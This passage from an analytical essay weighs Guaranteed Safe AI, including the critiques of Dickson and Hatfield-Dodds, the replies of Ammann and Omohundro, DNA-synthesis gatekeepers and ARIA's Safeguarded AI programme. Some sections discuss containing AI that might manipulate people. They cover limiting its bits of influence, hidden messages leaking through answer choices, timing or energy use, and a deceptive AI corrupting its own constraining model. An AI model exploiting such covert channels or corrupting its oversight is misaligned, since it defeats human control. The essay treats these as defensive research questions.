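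A robot carrying boiling water down a corridor in the nursing home might infer from a resident's movements, with 98 per cent probability, that she is heading for the lounge and will stay out of its way. If that figure is accurate and the robot always proceeds, then in 100 such encounters there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one resident steps into its path. Under the set-based approach, the robot must be able to stop whichever way she turns. It will often wait unnecessarily, but its safety does not depend on inferring her intentions correctly.

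The two approaches can work together, with the robot using inferred goals to decide how to try to help and the set of possible movements limiting what it may do. Xuan described something close to this in *Beyond Preference Alignment*, a late 2024 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. They proposed that household robots turn spoken requests into formal goals and use planning algorithms that guarantee basic constraints, such as not colliding with people. They thought this was feasible because one can probably write down, or partly learn, a good enough model of a house.

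### Preferences and learned rewards

Some researchers hope to learn the safety specification from human judgements, as a reward function that scores outcomes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises three problems with this. Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions equally well, small errors in the assumptions about people can distort the result, and people usually cannot interpret the learned function.

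*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Xuan co-wrote, makes a more basic objection, rejecting the idea that an aligned system should maximise the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's added together. In the interview Xuan said that preferences are useful data about what people care about, but the wrong target. Xuan would instead target the standards that suit a system's social role, much as people expect certain conduct from a personal assistant whatever the client wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences form partly through interaction with AI, so a system could satisfy people by changing what they want.

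It seems to follow that a flawless proof about a perfectly learned reward function could still guarantee the wrong thing, though this is an inference and Xuan is not known to have said it about GS AI. Explicit standards for particular roles fit GS AI much better, because people can debate them and engineers can formalise at least some of them. By the same reasoning, the norm-learning project is closer to Xuan's philosophical position than CLIPS, which serves one person's inferred goal.

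### How reliable are language models?

If language models are to draft world models, their reliability matters. In the interview, Xuan doubted that scaling up language models would bring the 95 or 99 per cent reliability that much office work may require. Xuan expected hybrid systems to be necessary, but thought these might arrive quickly.

Xuan's doubt also covered language models with a few additions. This makes the forecast hard to score, because an agent that runs code and checks the results could count either as one of those models or as an early form of the hybrids Xuan had in mind.

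The assumptions in a world model need to be very reliable because errors accumulate. If a draft model contains 20 independent assumptions, each with a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 36 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent, so somebody would still have to audit the draft.

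## What have critics objected to, and how well do the replies hold up?

In August 2024, three months after the position paper was published, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of formal verification as a route to AI safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, attended the workshop where the paper took shape but declined an offer to co-author it. Both critics value formal verification in its usual role but doubt that it can do what GS AI requires. Ammann and Omohundro wrote the main replies, each speaking only for themselves.

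### A proof about a model is not a proof about the world

Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of a failed Mars mission, so even perfect code would leave most of the risk.

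In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that GS AI hasn't solved the problem and has "just moved it around a bit", because a developer with a proof must still convince everyone that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see that effort go directly into listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can leave many details unspecified and still support a true bound, an approach called sound overapproximation. Suppose the nursing home's tank holds 200 litres of water at no more than 45°C, and its heater delivers at most 6 kilowatts. Warming a litre by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the tank warms by at most 0.43 degrees a minute. After five minutes its average temperature cannot exceed 47.2°C. The engineers don't need to know how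 much heat escapes or how many residents shower, because escaping heat and cold refill water can only lower the temperature. They also don't need the complete data on the starting state that Dickson thought a proof would require, only an upper limit on the starting temperature.

After an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of 71°C. That limit is still correct, but it no longer shows that the water is safe. Engineers can get a useful limit by measuring the tank's temperature every five minutes and redoing the calculation each time. Ammann defends short guarantees on similar grounds.

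A more serious difficulty is that hot water rises. If all the heat stays in the top 50 litres, where the outlet is, the water there could reach 53.6°C within the same five minutes. The bound on the average temperature would still be correct, but a resident could get scalded. So useful bounds don't require complete knowledge, but somebody has to know which simplifications err on the safe side.

Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that informative sound bounds are feasible "risible". In the discussion below Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), a list of proposed projects, one commenter argued that standard methods would give uselessly wide bounds for a large language model. Omohundro explained why with the expression x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a method that treats the two x's as unrelated gives a range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x into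 ten pieces narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 20 inputs, splitting each range into ten would produce 10²⁰ combinations to check.

Omohundro proposes leaving the large network unverified and requiring it to produce a simple program or control rule, with a proof that this output meets the specification. Ammann agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, but likewise says that GS AI doesn't depend on reasoning about them. This answers the objection about weights, but many tasks may have no good solution simple enough to verify. The commenter thought the requirement would be "cripplingly uncompetitive" if it applied to every potentially dangerous use.

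*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a more general reason for optimism. An AI system that could plan a catastrophe would have to predict the effects of its actions, so its existence would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But that would not show that people could read or check such a model, which might exist only as billions of numbers inside the AI. The AI would also need accurate predictions only for the route to catastrophe it chose, whereas a verifier has to cover every route.

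Attackers also make the modelling harder. Omohundro points out that mechanical engineers have reliable models of steel beams, but someone who tampers with the beams' manufacture can invalidate those models. A bound that holds for accidents may therefore not hold for sabotage, so each guarantee has to specify which attackers it covers.

The objection is valid against any promise of certainty about the physical world, but Ammann makes no such promise. The reply shows that conditional guarantees can be worth having when the physics is simple and the time period is short. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in saying that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless, since engineers use monitoring to find out when the model no longer matches the world.

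### Safety in open settings

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argues that safety "in an open world cannot be proved", because a proof would need a perfect account of what the people writing it do not know. Even a perfect world model would not help without a statement of what counts as safe.

Ammann replies that a specification can describe the states that a particular system must avoid, such as an overloaded power line, without capturing safety in general. A separate requirement can cover performance. On this view, GS AI suits electrical grids, supply chains and similar domains that scientists understand well. Ammann concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and for problems that depend on what individual people do.

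Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but current or near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds acknowledges that the two arguments often come from different people. But both appear in Ammann's essay, which presents GS AI as a way to contain systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. One commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of that.

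The essay's implicit answer is to restrict what such a system can communicate. If a problem is proven to have exactly one correct solution, the system can only give that solution or decline to answer. This gives it one bit of influence, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message. When several solutions are acceptable, Ammann would limit how freely the system can choose among them. A free choice among 1,024 boiler schedules, for example, would give it ten bits of influence.

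Requiring every answer to be provably correct and unique is an ingenious defence against leaks for some tasks. A boiler schedule rarely has a single best form, but engineers could add a tie-breaking rule and require proof that the system followed it. Even so, one bit leaked every five minutes adds up to 288 bits a day, or about 36 characters of text. Commenters also noted that the time or energy a system takes to answer could carry information. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain possible under this requirement, but nobody in the discussion offered an estimate.

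Omohundro argues that proofs of safety are necessary because a complex system without one is very likely to be unsafe, and powerful AI will find any weaknesses in that system. That may well be right, but it doesn't show that anyone can produce such a proof.

Experience in cryptography is discouraging too. A commenter with a background in the field recalled that researchers had often proved a scheme secure, only for others to find an error in the proof or in the definition of security. These mistakes continued after decades of work on definitions much simpler than "safe". Hatfield-Dodds suggests that anyone who thinks specifications are easy try writing one for a biology laboratory. It would have to block dangerous outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on altering wild populations.

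Ammann's best remaining argument is that many narrow systems could together cover many uses. Verified software for water supplies and power grids would also make those targets harder to attack, whoever built the attacking AI. This protects potential victims but leaves the most general AI systems without a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds has the stronger argument about open settings.

### DNA synthesis

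Laboratories can buy machines that assemble DNA from a typed sequence, and some researchers fear that an AI system or a malicious user could use one to make a pathogen. Critics and defenders both use this example, but they have at least four different proposals in mind.

| Proposal | What somebody must establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The full proof that critics attack | How any given sequence would affect a human body | Far beyond present biology |
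| Example 4.7 in the position paper | An upper limit on the risk from each sequence | Needs a trustworthy model of biological harm |
| Omohundro's approved list | The machine makes nothing that is off the list | New research must wait for approval |
| Ammann's protein check | No protein of the virus lets it enter human cells | Covers infection only and blocks some therapies |

Hatfield-Dodds says a full proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson reaches a similar verdict by asking what it would take to simulate the effects of a new virus. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation might have to cover several years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity.

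Omohundro replies that the proposal never required anyone to predict the effects of a virus by computer. A biosafety board would decide which sequences are acceptable, and a gatekeeper between the AI and the machine would check each order against the board's list. The hard part would then be building a gatekeeper that nobody can bypass, which is a familiar kind of engineering problem. But a sequence of just 100 DNA letters can take about 10⁶⁰ forms, so a list can hold only a tiny share of the possible sequences. A laboratory that makes new sequences for a living would constantly have to ask the board for permission.

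Example 4.7 is more ambitious, since it would have a verifier show that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. Omohundro's reply doesn't work for this version. The critics exaggerate when they demand an exact simulation, because a bound can be loose, but somebody still has to justify the bound. Dickson adds that a small probability offers little protection against a determined adversary. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the check, 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

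Ammann tries to show how such a bound might work. For each pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells, a computer would model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus would count as harmless. With ten viral proteins and, say, 5,000 human ones, this would take 50,000 small simulations instead of a simulation of a whole body.

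The reduction in computing is impressive, but the check is not clearly sound. HIV normally needs two different human proteins to enter a cell, and influenza viruses attach to sugars, so a method that checked only pairs of proteins could miss both viruses. It would also not cover toxins, which can harm people without infecting them. Ammann acknowledges that the larger scheme, which includes a stock of antibodies against every flagged threat, is beyond current capabilities.

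The approved list is the most credible of the four because it requires the least biological knowledge. But it is open to another of Dickson's objections, that a buyer cannot easily tell whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, backed by tamper-resistant hardware. In 2026 ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, still counted this among the open problems of its programme on safety guarantees.

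### Will help from AI come too late?

People have historically needed years to verify even modest programs, so GS AI depends on AI to do much of the work. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but thought that modelling the world and specifying what is safe were harder. Major help with those tasks, Dickson argued, might come only with superintelligence, too late to matter.

The optimists were right about how soon AI would be able to prove hard theorems. In mid-2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer had checked it. Doubt about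 AI's ability to prove theorems is no longer a good reason to dismiss GS AI.

The same result illustrates how little a proof guarantees about the world. OpenAI's agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so although the theorem is correct, the equations stop being a good model of water at that extreme.

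AI has also become much better at writing verified programs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports success rates of 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 per cent in the general-purpose language Rust and 27 per cent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On a related task, the rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These figures are a year old and probably understate what models can do now. But such tests typically give the AI a formal specification and ask for code that satisfies it, so they leave out the step that worried Dickson.

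Evidence on modelling and specification is thinner. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 statement of ARIA's plans, Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. The programme was still developing a common language for world models that mix software, physics and chance, and was also funding research into how people could state what they want and spot hidden assumptions. This suggests that Dickson was right about where the bottleneck is.

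Ammann proposes using AI assistants here too, to draft parts of a model and look for surprising consequences. In the tank example, asking where the hot water collects would have exposed the error, and a current language model could probably ask that. Ammann also warns against automating the modelling completely, because a mistaken or deceptive AI could then corrupt the model that is supposed to constrain it. As long as people have to read the model, their reading speed limits the process. If an AI drafts 10,000 lines in an hour and a careful expert checks 100 lines an hour, the audit takes 100 hours.

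Although the mathematical tools arrived sooner than Dickson expected, the "too late" objection also applies to political agreement. ARIA's programme originally aimed, in part, to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. The May statement says that timely international consensus on this has become less likely, and it shifts the emphasis to making society more resilient.

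### Has anyone shown that it works?

Hatfield-Dodds calls GS AI "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration instead of more papers. The remark came less than a year after the position paper, and one commenter replied that nobody had promised significant projects by then. That was a fair defence at the time, but it gets weaker each year.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities from an international conference, includes verification and safety guarantees among the approaches worth pursuing, though this is evidence of official interest rather than of results. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark helped to organise it, so it is not a wholly independent endorsement of their paper. It also includes testing, monitoring and other methods, which is close to the mixed portfolio that Hatfield-Dodds favours.

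Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber agreed on a more concrete test. One of the projects in *Provably Safe AI* is a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 on the following terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design, if the proof does not rule out mechanical picking, or if makers have produced fewer than three consistent copies.
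- If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds.
- The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys.
- If nobody makes a credible attempt, or if it is unclear whether production took place, each gives half of their stake to charity.

About six months after they agreed, Goldhaber put the chance of winning below 10 per cent because no relevant project had started, but did not concede. At those stakes the bet breaks even at about 9 per cent, so Goldhaber could reasonably take it without thinking the lock was likely. The first deadline is the end of December 2026. Hatfield-Dodds looks set to win, as the discussion of the bet mentions no qualifying lock.

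A win for that reason would be only modest evidence about feasibility, because it would show that nobody was interested enough to build the lock in two years. A serious attempt that failed would have revealed where the method breaks down. Even the meaning of "pick" was unclear, and one reader asked whether an electronic key that adjusts its own shape would count. The participants left such questions to an arbiter, which is not possible in a formal proof.

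The largest test so far is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead drafters, was its first director. The plan was to develop mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them and apply the result to industrial systems.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicant teams. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

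This was a sensible response to progress in AI, and it supports Ammann's earlier claim that such progress would help. It also removed one route to a full demonstration. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a showcase was a formally verified firewall protecting connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some theory projects as closed and others as active, including one on certifying AI agents led by Alessandro Abate, another co-author of the position paper. Applications for cybersecurity funding were still open in September 2026.

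The cybersecurity work has good precedent. About a decade ago, the American defence research programme HACMS put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carried people, and the verified parts withstood attacks by professional hackers. But software is the easiest setting for GS AI, since its rules are known exactly. A verified firewall would be valuable even if nobody could model a hospital or an economy.

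The charge of vaporware is fair for the complete proposal in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" but too harsh for its components. The architecture already works for conventional controllers and limited physical tasks, as in aviation and railways. But Ammann's May 2026 statement describes no finished system that puts all three components (a world model, a safety specification and a verifier) around a frontier AI model and controls its effects in the physical world.
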